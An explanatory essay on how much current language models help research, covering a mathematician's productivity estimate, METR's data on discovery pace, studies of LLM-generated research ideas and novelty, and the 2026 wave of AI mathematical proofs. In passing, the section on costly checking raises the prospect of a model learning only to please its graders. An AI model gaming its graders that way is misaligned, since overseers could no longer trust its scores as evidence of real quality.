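Aaron Pixton, a mathematician at the University of Michigan, estimates in *Large Language Models in Math* (2026) that the models speed up his daily research by no more than about 15%, although he uses them fairly often. He wrote this in August 2026, before the autumn's new models came out, and he expects other mathematicians' experience to vary a great deal.

Most of the benefit comes from technical help. A coding agent can compute an example that is too messy to do by hand, and Pixton checks the result about as carefully as he would check his own program. Models also format his slides, draw his diagrams and find papers. In August 2025, he suspected that every finite connected graph has a natural vector space of polynomials whose dimension equals the graph's number of spanning trees (ways to link all the points without a loop). This idea is hard to look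 up by keyword, but searching by meaning led him almost immediately to something very close to what he wanted.

Coding and searching were never a large part of Pixton's time, which limits how much a model can speed him up by doing them. If they take 13% of his week, a model that did both instantly would make him about 15% faster at most, since 1/0.87 is about 1.15. Pixton says the main bottleneck is his own understanding, which comes mostly from thinking alone or talking with colleagues.

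He thinks the models explain papers badly, because they either bury the important points in details or summarise so heavily that the result is wrong or meaningless. He considers summaries dangerous because a reader can miss a condition that the main theorem depends on, so he would rather skim the introduction.

Models work better for Pixton as sanity checkers. He may think a statement has a standard proof that he has forgotten, or he may have two apparent facts that contradict each other. He writes out the problem in full, asks a model whether he is missing something simple, and takes a break, since a serious reply can take up to three hours. Writing the question often clears up the confusion before he sends it. If the model finds a counterexample, he can usually confirm it quickly. If it claims that a long argument is needed, he has to check the model's work himself.

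Pixton hadn't found the models particularly useful as problem solvers in his research. He admires some of the year's widely publicised results, but says they obscure a low success rate on problems that there is reason to think are hard. Many of his own problems ask for "a good formula for X" or "a nice description" of some structure, and he finds these harder for models than "prove or disprove P". An answer to such a problem can be correct without being good. For example, you can find the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n by adding them one by one or by using n(n+1)/2. A program can confirm that both methods are correct, but a mathematician wants the second because it is short, fast to use and easy to combine with other results.

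In his most detailed example, Pixton asked a model to attempt a proof using an approach he suggested. The answer had four substantial steps. The first contained a small observation that Pixton hadn't noticed. Each of the other three relied on a believable lemma (an intermediate result) with a very sketchy or incorrect justification. He spent a few days trying to understand the lemmas and get the model to repair its arguments, then gave up and found a better argument to replace all three. In hindsight, he thinks he should have taken the observation and ignored the rest.

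The proof was invalid but contained something useful, so a grader could correctly have failed or passed it, depending on which of the two they were checking. Neither grade would have reflected the lost days. Pixton also rarely got an observation that concrete. He now asks such questions mainly because the first paragraph of an answer may show him a different way of looking at the problem, and he may not try to verify a long proof at all.

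Pixton wrote a similar report in August 2025. The biggest change since then is that some exchanges with models now improve his understanding of mathematics, even after allowing for the time they take. He dates this change to 2026 and still calls the effect relatively small. This is one person's estimate of his own speed, but he separates the kinds of work in enough detail to show why a mathematician could see dramatic results in the news and only a modest change in their own work.

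### Whether cheap checking explains the difference

A common explanation is that models improve fastest where results are quick to check, because reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at each of 10,000 problems. If a program can check an attempt in one second, a thousand machines can check all ten million in under three hours. If an expert needs half an hour for each, checking them all would take about 2,500 working years. For a choice of research direction, the first reliable score might take two years.

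Easy checking also helps after a model is trained, since an agent can try a hundred solutions and keep the one that passes. Mantell and Stewart report a good example from Slay the Spire, a difficult strategy video game that takes plenty of planning but always ends in a clear win or loss. In six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty.

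Experience with philosophy also fits the explanation, though the evidence is thin. In *Are Frontier Reasoning Models useful on hard-to-verify problems?*, Dagon (2026) describes the models as helpful with such questions but not groundbreaking, and asks whether anyone has seen a jump like the one in mathematics and coding.

METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) collects public records of discoveries, whether people or AI made them, and looks for a change of pace around January 2026. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain despite its checks.

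| Area | What METR counted | Earlier pace | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws | cURL, a data-transfer tool | 9 in 2025 | 36 by 24 June |
| Security flaws | OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
| Security flaws | Firefox, a web browser | 210 in 2025 | 342 by 4 August |
| Mathematics | New combinatorics preprints | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Optimisation | Playing strength of Stockfish, a chess program | About 50 rating points a year | No sign of a faster rise |
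| Optimisation | Annual speed gain of Gurobi, a planning program | 13%, 8.6% and 13.1% in 2022–2024 | No release yet; 0.6% in 2025 |

The number of security flaws has risen faster since then. Microsoft fixed 1,243 in all of 2025 and more than 1,400 in October 2026 alone, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026). Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports that more than 100,000 had been recorded across all software in 2026 by mid-November.

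Some flaws matter more than others. In METR's data for cURL, 12 of the 15 flaws with some mark of AI involvement had the lowest severity rating, compared with 10 of the other 21. Confirming that a flaw exists takes less work than finding out whether an attacker could do much with it.

METR thought progress in mathematics had probably accelerated, but found this hard to measure. More preprints don't necessarily mean more discoveries, so METR also looked at lists of open problems that mathematicians had drawn up years earlier. AI had helped to settle three of these problems in 2026, which METR called weak evidence. The evidence became much stronger that autumn. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the six months to early December, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

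### The puzzle of optimisation

Optimisation means making something faster, smaller or more efficient, and the result is usually easy to measure. METR looked at seven long-running records and found no clear acceleration in any of them. If easy checking were enough to speed up progress, it should have done so here as well.

AI has contributed to two public contests in which people compete to train a model as fast as possible. In the first, the goal is an image-recognition program with 94% accuracy, and the company Hiverge used its AI system to cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%. That is a real gain, but not unusually large for the contest. In the second, the goal is a small language model, and the five improvements attributed to AI account for a fairly small share of the total. Stockfish's records list only one change attributed to a language model, which made the program 0.6% faster.

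Models seem able to help with such work. METR's pilot with the fine-tuning script is one sign. METR also cites a January 2026 experiment in which Yuksekgonul and colleagues used a simple model and very little computing power to improve the best known result on all five optimisation problems they tried. Models may well get good at optimisation partly because results are easy to check, but that hasn't been enough to raise the overall pace.

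METR offers four possible reasons. People may have spent far more on finding security flaws; Anthropic alone has offered up to $100 million in model credits for finding and fixing them. Some tasks may be harder for models than others, either inherently or because developers trained models less for them. Companies may keep their best optimisations secret. And poor data may hide an acceleration in fields where discoveries are hard to track.

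Companies could plausibly be keeping AI training methods secret. Google DeepMind says its AlphaEvolve system made one important part of Gemini's software 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%, and companies have little reason to announce every such gain. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study from November that found AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Outsiders may also have weaker tools for this work, because Anthropic has limited how much the public version of Fable 5 helps develop frontier language models. But secrecy is a poor explanation for Stockfish, since an AI company would gain little by hiding a better chess program.

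Spending is a better explanation there, though it doesn't fit every case. Jerry Tworek, an AI researcher, pointed out that people had already spent a lot of tokens on the language-model contest with "not much coming out of it yet". To separate the effects of spending and difficulty, researchers could give one model equal budgets for security flaws, open conjectures and optimisation records, then compare the results.

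Part of the gap may come from how records work. A list of security flaws grows with every new find, but an optimisation record changes only when someone beats every earlier result. If attempts are independent and equally good on average, the expected number of records in n attempts is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is about 5.2 for 100 attempts and 7.5 for 1,000. Going from 100 to 1,000 attempts would therefore produce ten times as many separate finds but only about 44% more records. Better models would make better attempts and break more records than this, but they would also be competing with years of work by people who had already found the easy improvements.

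METR's comparison can't test the other half of the explanation, that progress is slower where checking is expensive. As METR notes, most physicists, chemists and biologists rely on their peers' judgement of their work, which no single number captures, so there is no record to plot. The evidence for that half comes from tests such as TASTE and Epoch's, which are small and recent. A more direct experiment would be to choose one task that models do badly, such as designing a clear chart, and pay experts to grade enough attempts to train on. If the models then caught up with human designers on new briefs, a lack of feedback had probably been holding them back. If they learned only to please those graders, more feedback of the same kind would not be enough.

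## Deciding whether an idea is new

Experts who agree that a piece of work is good can still disagree about whether it contains a new idea. Often they mean different things by "new", and evidence that settles the question for one meaning does not settle it for another.

### Four senses of "new"

An idea can be new to the person who has it but already known to others. In 1994, the medical researcher Mary Tai published a way to estimate the area under a patient's blood-sugar curve by cutting the area into slices with straight tops. Other researchers soon pointed out that this was the trapezoidal rule, which students learn in introductory calculus. Tai may have worked it out without help, but the method wasn't new.

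An idea is new to the record if nobody has written it down before. In 1846, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where an unseen planet should be, and observers in Berlin found Neptune very close to that spot. The discovery was new to the record, although Le Verrier had relied entirely on Newton's laws.

A recombination is a new result obtained by joining known ideas or methods. An example is the link between magnesium and migraine, which Patel used in his question to Amodei. The relevant facts about magnesium and about migraine were already in print, but hardly anyone had read them together.

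A new framework is a set of concepts that changes which questions people can ask. Euclid's geometry assumes that for any straight line and any point not on it, exactly one line through the point is parallel to the first line. In the 1820s and 1830s, Nikolai Lobachevsky and János Bolyai published geometries without this assumption. People could then ask which geometry fits physical space, a question that made little sense when there was only one.

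*On the Creativity of AI Agents* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) describes how the philosopher Margaret Boden similarly divides creativity into three kinds. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as with magnesium and migraine. Exploratory creativity finds new things within an existing set of rules, as Le Verrier did. Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves, so that people can think things that were previously inconceivable. The paper gives the invention of a new non-Euclidean geometry as an example.

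The standard definition of creativity, from the psychologists Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger, requires an idea to be both original and effective. Tai's rule was useful but not original, so it doesn't qualify, and neither does a random string of words, which is original but has no use. Boden adds surprise. Similarly, most patent laws require that an invention not be obvious to someone skilled in the field, as well as being useful and not previously disclosed. The requirements beyond originality matter for LLMs because they can easily produce ideas that nobody had thought worth writing down.

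Darwin's theory of natural selection shows how the classes overlap. Darwin combined Thomas Malthus's argument that populations outgrow their food supply with what breeders knew about inherited differences. The theory was a recombination of existing ideas, but it also gave biology a new framework. So we can't judge how much an idea might change a field just from knowing that it recombines earlier ones.

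That effect can take years to appear. The Linnean Society of London heard Darwin's and Alfred Russel Wallace's papers on natural selection in July 1858, and its president later remarked that the year had brought no striking discoveries. Franceschelli and Musolesi call testing for transformational creativity an open and perhaps unsolvable problem. They and the van der Schaar Lab's *Creativity in Machine Learning* argue that LLMs are capable of combinational and exploratory creativity but struggle with the transformational kind. Their reasons mostly concern how the models work and need a separate test.

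### Checking a single idea

Somebody may already have had the idea under another name, so that is the first thing to check. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He deleted the post after Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues these problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers that already contained the answers, one of them about twenty years old.

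The searches were useful because they corrected the catalogue, but the solutions they found were new only to the person who kept it. A model can also make an old argument look new without searching, if the old paper was in its training data and the model reproduces the argument without citing it.

Searching by title or keyword often misses an earlier version of an idea. Someone looking through diabetes journals for Tai's method might have found nothing, while a calculus textbook had it under "area under a curve". It helps to describe the problem and the mechanism in plain words and search neighbouring fields for that description. LLMs are good at this kind of search, as Pixton found with his graphs. A match should have the same central object and work the same way, even if every name is different. A failed search makes it more likely that the idea is new, but doesn't prove it.

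The next check is how much of the idea came from the prompt. A mathematician who writes "try treating this as a problem about random walks" may have contributed the decisive step. Wen, Ma and Liang (2026), in *Priced Guidance*, give a way to measure such hints. If the model assigned probability p to a hint before a person supplied it, the hint is worth −log2 p bits. A hint with a probability of 1/2 is worth 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 is worth about 10.

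Discarding failed attempts also supplies information. Someone who reads 1,000 proposals and keeps one adds up to log2 1,000, or again about 10 bits. This doesn't make the idea less new, but it affects who deserves the credit. The whole system found the idea if a program did the sorting, but if a professor did it, the professor's judgement was part of the discovery. A report of an AI discovery should therefore include the full prompt, the number of attempts and the method of choosing among them.

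Specialists should then judge the idea without knowing where it came from. If the idea combines fields, it needs at least one specialist from each, because an idea that surprises a neurologist may be routine to a nutritionist. Finally, someone has to carry out the idea. The best evidence on these last two steps comes from a pair of experiments at Stanford.

### Ideas that looked better on paper

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 researchers in natural language processing (NLP, the study of how computers handle language) to write one research proposal each. Each proposal had to describe a new way of prompting a language model, on one of seven topics such as factual accuracy or computer code. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics, using the same instructions and template.

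The agent began with 4,000 short ideas per topic. Each prompt included the titles of earlier ideas and an instruction not to repeat them, yet only about 200 of the 4,000 were distinct. The agent compared ideas in pairs and kept those that won most often. An LLM rewrote all the proposals, both human and AI, in one style. In a small test, experts could then identify the AI proposals only half the time, which is no better than guessing.

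Seventy-nine researchers reviewed the proposals blind. On a scale from 1 to 10, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, but that difference could easily have been chance. When one of the authors, rather than the agent, chose the AI ideas, their overall score rose from 4.85 to 5.34.

The comparison favoured the model in one important way, because it set the model's selected ideas against ordinary ideas from the experts. The agent submitted the winners from about 200 candidates per topic, while 37 of the 49 experts thought up their idea on the spot. On average, the experts placed their submitted idea in the top 43% of their own past ideas, so it was roughly typical for them.

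In 80 of the 298 reviews, the reviewers linked to existing papers to argue that a proposal wasn't new. But they often disagreed about which proposals were good. When Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to pick the best and worst quarters of the proposals, the other half agreed with 56.1% of the choices, compared with 50% expected by chance.

The follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), tested whether the ideas worked. It randomly assigned 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. The researchers could change details such as the dataset but not the method. Other experts reviewed the results blind.

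| Average score (1–10) | AI, before | AI, after | Human, before | Human, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. Their final scores were also slightly lower, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance. The experiment therefore shows that the AI ideas had looked better than they were, but not that they were worse than the experts' ideas.

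One reason is that the first reviewers often assumed a method would work and judged how exciting it would be if it did. The AI proposals also included work that was too expensive to carry out. Six called for studies with human evaluators, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring, though removing those six from the analysis didn't change the conclusion. Selection may have contributed too. An agent that keeps the most attractive of 200 proposals will tend to keep some that are attractive for reasons unrelated to whether they work, and the experts' ideas weren't selected this way.

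The fall in novelty is odd, because running an experiment doesn't change what was already in the literature. The reviewers may have noticed overlaps once they saw a full paper. Novelty scores probably also reflect enthusiasm to some extent. In the 2024 study, scores for novelty and excitement had a correlation of 0.72. Asking reviewers for the closest earlier work, as well as a score, would therefore be a better way to find out whether an idea is new to the literature.

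Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024 and did not write long reasoning text before answering, so these results are out of date for today's models. The lesson about judging proposals before anyone has tried them probably still holds.

### Whether models keep having the same idea

The 3,800 repeats in the Stanford experiment suggest that a model asked for many ideas may keep returning to a few. Two much larger studies of this repetition, both from 2026, reached apparently opposite conclusions about whether reasoning helps.

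Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, collected 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They extracted the puzzle that each preprint's authors had tried to solve, removed anything that revealed the authors' own hypothesis, and asked 26 models for new hypotheses. They then sent the authors five of the resulting hypotheses to rate. The 6,749 scientists who took part, about 6% of those invited, supplied 25,139 complete sets of ratings.

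Models without reasoning text tended to produce similar ideas for the same puzzle, whichever company had built them. Reasoning models' ideas varied more. All 26 models proposed null hypotheses, such as "this drug has no effect on memory", less often than the scientists did. Bao and colleagues suggest that the models learned from a literature in which negative results rarely appear. The researchers' prompt may also have contributed, because it asked for "publishable" and "novel" hypotheses, and journals are known to prefer positive findings.

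The title of the paper claims more than this evidence supports. Bao and colleagues say they could not draw a robust conclusion about whether reasoning models or humans had more varied ideas. The reasoning models they tested, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, were from 2025 or earlier. The scientists knew an AI had written the ideas and did not rate any human ideas alongside them, so their ratings can't show that people would have done better.

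The ratings show that a scientist's interest in an idea can differ from its novelty. Scientists rated AI ideas that resembled their own as less novel but more likely to be true, and were more willing to pursue them. In general, a one-point rise in an idea's perceived chance of being true raised their willingness to pursue it by about 0.31 points, compared with only 0.12 for novelty. Asking specialists whether they would use an idea is a good test of usefulness, but it can penalise originality.

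In the other study, *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) took 11,683 published papers, mostly from machine learning and the natural sciences, and identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired each one. They gave nine models the titles and abstracts of a paper's earlier works and asked for one new idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, then sorted all the ideas, including its own, by why each was worth pursuing and what kind of method it used.

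The models proposed combining things far more often than people did. Between 47.1% and 64.2% of the models' ideas started from the observation that two literatures or methods were disconnected, compared with 12.1% of the human ideas. When Chen and colleagues reduced the ideas from two of the models to one-sentence summaries, "integrate" was the main verb in 34.2% of them, compared with 2.35% for the human ideas. People were about ten times as likely as the models to propose replacing something, such as one faulty component of an existing method.

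Turning on reasoning made the imbalance worse in both models where Chen and colleagues tried it. The share of ideas about joining disconnected work rose from 49.7% to 71.1% for Qwen3-8B, a small model, and from 52.2% to 59.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The share of Qwen3-8B's ideas that would have to move to another category to match the human pattern rose from 38% to 59%.

Both results about reasoning can be true. Bao and colleagues compared different models and measured how far apart their hypotheses were in meaning, while Chen and colleagues changed one setting on the same model and counted types of proposal. If a model suggested combining gene data with climate records, and then chess with protein folding, the two proposals would be far apart in meaning but of the same type. Two models are also too few to establish what reasoning does in general, especially as neither was among the strongest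 available.

The task itself encouraged the models to connect papers, because Chen and colleagues gave them a handful and asked them to look for gaps across them. The human researchers had chosen their own reading and may have started from a failed experiment. Other wordings of the prompt gave similar results, but the models still started with a handful of papers. The human ideas had also survived years of work and peer review, while the models' ideas were first attempts. A fairer comparison would include the ideas that researchers dropped.

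Even so, the finding changes how we should understand Patel's old question about missing connections. Given a few related papers, models propose connections four to five times as often as human authors do. At least in this setting, models have less trouble producing combinations than choosing which ones deserve attention and identifying when a problem needs something else.

### Asking for something different

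How narrow a model's ideas are depends partly on what people ask for. *AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026) tested this with an exercise from psychology in which people invent a creature from another planet. People usually give it familiar features, such as legs and a head with two eyes. *AlienBench* gave ten models six versions of the task and counted how many of ten biological features differed in kind from those of Earth animals. A creature that rolled scored a point for movement, but one with six legs did not, because it still walked as Earth animals do.

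GPT-6 Astra averaged 3.07 out of 10 with a plain prompt and 9.61 when the prompt asked for a creature as different from Earth life as possible. Every model scored at least 8.68 with the second prompt, including GPT-6 Luna, which scored 2.16 with the plain one. Answers to the plain prompt therefore greatly understated how far the models could depart from what is familiar.

This part of the study is reasonably convincing because it compares each model with itself, but the comparison with people is not. A hundred paid online participants averaged 1.93, lower than every model, but any feature they left out was scored as Earth-like. Someone paid a fixed sum for a short task has little reason to describe a creature's metabolism. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen acknowledge that the score mixes originality with length and that the models were trained on a great deal of science fiction.

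The test also covers only half of the standard definition of creativity, because nobody checked whether the creatures made biological sense. Ministral 3 14B, a small model that few researchers would choose for difficult work, had the highest average. Researchers can easily get stranger proposals by asking for them, but those proposals may also be worse.

### How much help a model needs to reach a particular idea

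Wen and colleagues tested how close models come to ideas that researchers had later. They chose 87 popular deep-learning papers published between May and September 2026 and removed any that a model could recall from the title. A model then tried to work out each paper's central idea by asking multiple-choice questions, which a second model, Fable 5, answered using a summary of the paper. Before each answer, the first model had to assign a probability to every option.

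In one of their examples, the model generates a question about which field the idea belongs to and assigns computer vision a 30% probability. If that is the right answer, the hint provides −log2 0.3, or about 1.7 bits, of information. The questions continue until a judging model classifies the proposed idea as having the same central object and mechanism as the real one. If the hints total K bits, the model would reach the idea without them at least once in 2ᴷ attempts on average, by choosing answers at random according to its own probabilities.

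Fable 5.1 needed the fewest hints, with a median of 69.9 bits, and Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra needed less than two bits more. Fable's result guarantees a success rate of only about one in 10²¹ without hints. That low rate is weak evidence about the quality of the model's other ideas, because a model choosing equally among a billion excellent ideas would have a one-in-a-billion chance of producing any particular one. Wen and colleagues also have no human baseline, and a good researcher might also need many hints to guess what a stranger would publish in August.

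The method is more useful for comparing models. GLM 5.3 and its predecessor GLM 5.2 share the same pre-training, but further training reduced the median from 100.6 bits to 53.4 on an earlier set of papers, using a looser standard for a match. Each bit removed doubles the guaranteed chance of success, so this reduction multiplies it by more than a hundred trillion. That is hard to reconcile with the view that a model's range of ideas stays fixed after pre-training, though some of the gain could come from estimating probabilities better.

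For the papers on which Opus 5 succeeded, about 60% of the bits went to supplying missing keywords, the concepts that the idea depended on, and only about 16% went to identifying the field. Thinking for longer had little consistent effect. It raised the median number of bits needed for Opus 5 and lowered it slightly for Fable 5.1. Spreading the attempts across Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra worked better, cutting the median to 55.8 bits, because the papers that were easy differed from model to model.

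The method has weak points. Language models wrote the summaries and judged the matches, and Wen and colleagues noticed that some of the accepted ideas were vague. A clumsy set of questions could also make a model look worse than it is. Since the test scores ideas by whether they match a published one, it can't detect a better idea that nobody has published.

### The best idea and the average one

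The experiments differ in what they asked the models to do and in which ideas they counted.

| Study | Models tested | Did the prompt ask for variety? | Which ideas it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues, 2024 and 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes, it forbade repeats | Selected AI ideas against experts' typical ones |
| Bao and colleagues | 26 models, none newer than 2025 | It asked for creative, untested ideas | Average ratings and spread |
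| Chen and colleagues | Nine, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | No, it asked for one idea | The mix of types |
| Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen | Ten, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | One of six prompts asked for maximum difference from Earth life | Average departure from the familiar |
| Wen and colleagues | Five, including Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | Yes, it asked for eight distinct candidates at a time | The chance of a rare hit |

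None of them measures the best idea a current model can produce. A model can make far more attempts than a person, so its best idea may still be good even if its ideas are narrow in range or mediocre on average. There is a hint of this in Chen and colleagues' data, where Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas were concentrated in fewer types than the human ones but individually scored slightly better for identifying a precise obstacle and avoiding generic wording.

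Suppose the quality of a researcher's ideas averages 5 and a model's averages 4, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The best of ten ideas from the researcher will score about 6.5 on average, and the best of 1,000 independent ideas from the model about 7.2. If only 5% of the model's ideas are distinct, as in the Stanford experiment, it has just 50 different ideas, and the best will score about 6.2. Repetition can therefore remove a model's advantage even if no single idea gets worse.

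Somebody also has to recognise the best idea. Bao and colleagues found that none of the general-purpose models they used as judges gave ratings that correlated with the scientists' by more than 0.35. If the scientists' ratings measured true quality, a judge at that level would pick an idea rated about 5.1 from the model's 1,000 independent ideas, and one rated about 5.5 from the researcher's ten. The researcher would end up with the better project even though the model's best idea was better than any of the researcher's.

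Training can make models better at judging novelty. Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, on the scientists' ratings. In 69% of biology comparisons, the trained model picked the idea that a scientist had rated as more novel. Well-known reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences, did so close to 50% of the time. The answer format caused some of the untrained models' errors. OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research was right 43% of the time when it scored ideas separately, but 61% when it compared two directly. As the Stanford reviewers found, predicting scientists' ratings is different from predicting which ideas will work.

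A mathematician trying to prove a stated conjecture doesn't need this kind of judge, because a proof checker can pick out the one valid proof among a thousand attempts.

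## What the mathematical results of 2026 show about new ideas

Mathematics is the strongest test of whether language models can produce new ideas, because a proof is either correct or incorrect. Authors now write many proofs in Lean, a programming language in which software checks that every step follows from the definitions and earlier results. Authors must mark any skipped step with the word "sorry", so a proof without that word is complete. People still have to confirm that the theorem in Lean is the one they meant, but they only need to read the statement and its definitions to do so.

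A correct proof can consist entirely of old ideas, so after mathematicians verify one, they still have to work out which ideas it uses.

### From a thesis chapter to the Riemann hypothesis

Around the end of April 2026, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers gave ChatGPT 5.5 Pro several open questions about sums of whole numbers. Gowers (2026) recounts in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* that the model answered the first in 17 minutes. It then took just under two hours to greatly improve a result by Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT. Gowers thought this improvement would make a reasonable chapter of a PhD thesis, and he says he contributed no mathematics.

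In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a geometry conjecture that had been open since 1946. On 1 August, OpenAI published results on ten problems that had been open for at least a decade. All ten came with complete Lean proofs, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026). OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that staff helped write the manuscripts and the Lean code, but the system generated the mathematical arguments.

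On 8 September, an OpenAI model solved one of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize problems by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. The work had human precursors, including a 2013 simulation by the mathematicians Hou and Luo, described in Quanta Magazine, of a possible breakdown of related equations inside a cylinder.

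OpenAI then released results on 372 problems on 6 October. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which many mathematicians considered the most important open problem in their field. The hypothesis is that certain zeros of a function linked to the prime numbers all lie on one line. Claude had failed to prove it in August, but according to Anthropic, that attempt raised the proven minimum share of these zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

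The Riemann proof is 17 million lines of Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof-checking programs. Within four more days, Anthropic and OpenAI had each proved VP ≠ VNP, an easier relative of the question of whether P equals NP. In that time OpenAI had also settled how fast a computer can in principle multiply two large grids of numbers.

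### What a single prompt achieved in October

OpenAI's October release is the largest body of evidence on how models handle single-prompt research tasks. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all 372 results came from one agent working from one prompt. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result and give most of the figures needed to judge the release as a whole.

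| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | About 4,000 | |
| Problems with a published result | 372 | 9.3% of problems tried |
| Fully solved | About 234 | 63% of results |
| Solved only in special cases | About 100 | 27% of results |
| Complete Lean proof | About 156 | 42% of results |
| Proof repaired by 10 October | 14 | 3.8% of results |
| Proof withdrawn by 10 October | 3 | 0.8% of results |

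Mathematicians found 17 faults within four days, in about 5% of the results. If all 17 were in results without a Lean proof, the rate among those was about 8%. Both figures will probably rise as more people read the papers, although Leech and colleagues note that repairs are normal in research mathematics.

These tasks were about as closed as research tasks can be, because people had already stated the problems. Many had been well known for decades, so the model never had to decide what was worth proving. It did have to plan each proof, choose the methods and find another approach when one failed, all without help, which is much more than following a known procedure. The release is therefore strong evidence that models can do hard technical work without a person guiding them, but it provides little evidence about how they perform on open-ended tasks.

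OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results, so readers can't tell how much of the mathematics in the rest came from the prompts. One of the most important results, about the zeros that the Riemann hypothesis concerns, didn't come from the standard procedure. Leech and colleagues infer from this that it needed far more than three hours of computing.

Nobody had finished these tasks, and the model's success rate was well below 50%, so the results do not show that the model has a time horizon of decades.

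### Why the failures matter

OpenAI's model made publishable progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or roughly one in 11, and fully solved one in 17. The number of problems tried matters because the list of successes would look the same if OpenAI had tried 400 or 40,000. At these rates, the model would probably not solve a particular mathematician's favourite problem, unless there is reason to think it is easier than most on OpenAI's list.

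In August, OpenAI gave no such count, and Willison (2026) noted at the time that nobody outside the company knew how many problems had used up their budget without a solution. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown confirming that the company had tried other major problems without success. Brown added that OpenAI hadn't spent much on each one and could use much more computing power.

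The success rate also affects how much to trust a result that no computer has checked. Suppose the model produces a plausible manuscript for every problem and a referee wrongly accepts 5% of the bad ones. Of 4,000 manuscripts, the referee accepts the 372 good ones and about 181 bad ones, so about a third of the accepted proofs are wrong. If the model had solved 45% of the problems, the same referee would accept 1,800 good proofs and 110 bad ones, and only about 6% would be wrong. In practice, a model may report that it found no proof instead of writing a bad one, and OpenAI's filter seems to have worked much better than this referee. Even so, checking proofs in Lean matters more when most attempts fail.

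OpenAI reported the 45% rate in an earlier announcement, as Leech and colleagues point out. The two sets of problems may have differed in difficulty, so the fall from 45% to 9% doesn't mean that the model got worse. Henry Wilton, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), complained that OpenAI hadn't explained how it selected its problems. Without that information, readers can't tell whether the rate applies to other problems.

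The rate also doesn't show what would happen with more attempts. If every problem had an independent 9.3% chance of being solved on each attempt, ten attempts would solve about 62% of them. If 9.3% of the problems were easy for the model and the rest impossible, ten attempts would solve no more than one did. The real figure is presumably somewhere in between. In *100+ reactions*, Xiaolei Wu recalls asking ChatGPT many times about Thompson's group F, a much-studied object in algebra. Wu never got an answer, but OpenAI's internal model solved the problem. Wu had failed because of some mixture of a weaker model and too little computing power.

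The failures matter little in assigning credit for the proofs, though, because picking out the successful tenth of the attempts adds only about 3.4 bits of information per result (log2 of 4,000/372), compared with 10 bits for choosing one proposal out of a thousand. Nearly all of the work in each proof came from the model, its prompt or the literature it had learned.

### Whether models mainly find counterexamples

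Most of the famous problems that models had solved by early August involved finding an object that people had doubted could exist. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) asked whether this was the models' speciality. If so, it would be a fairly narrow ability, since a search program that chose well where to look might come across a counterexample without developing much of an argument.

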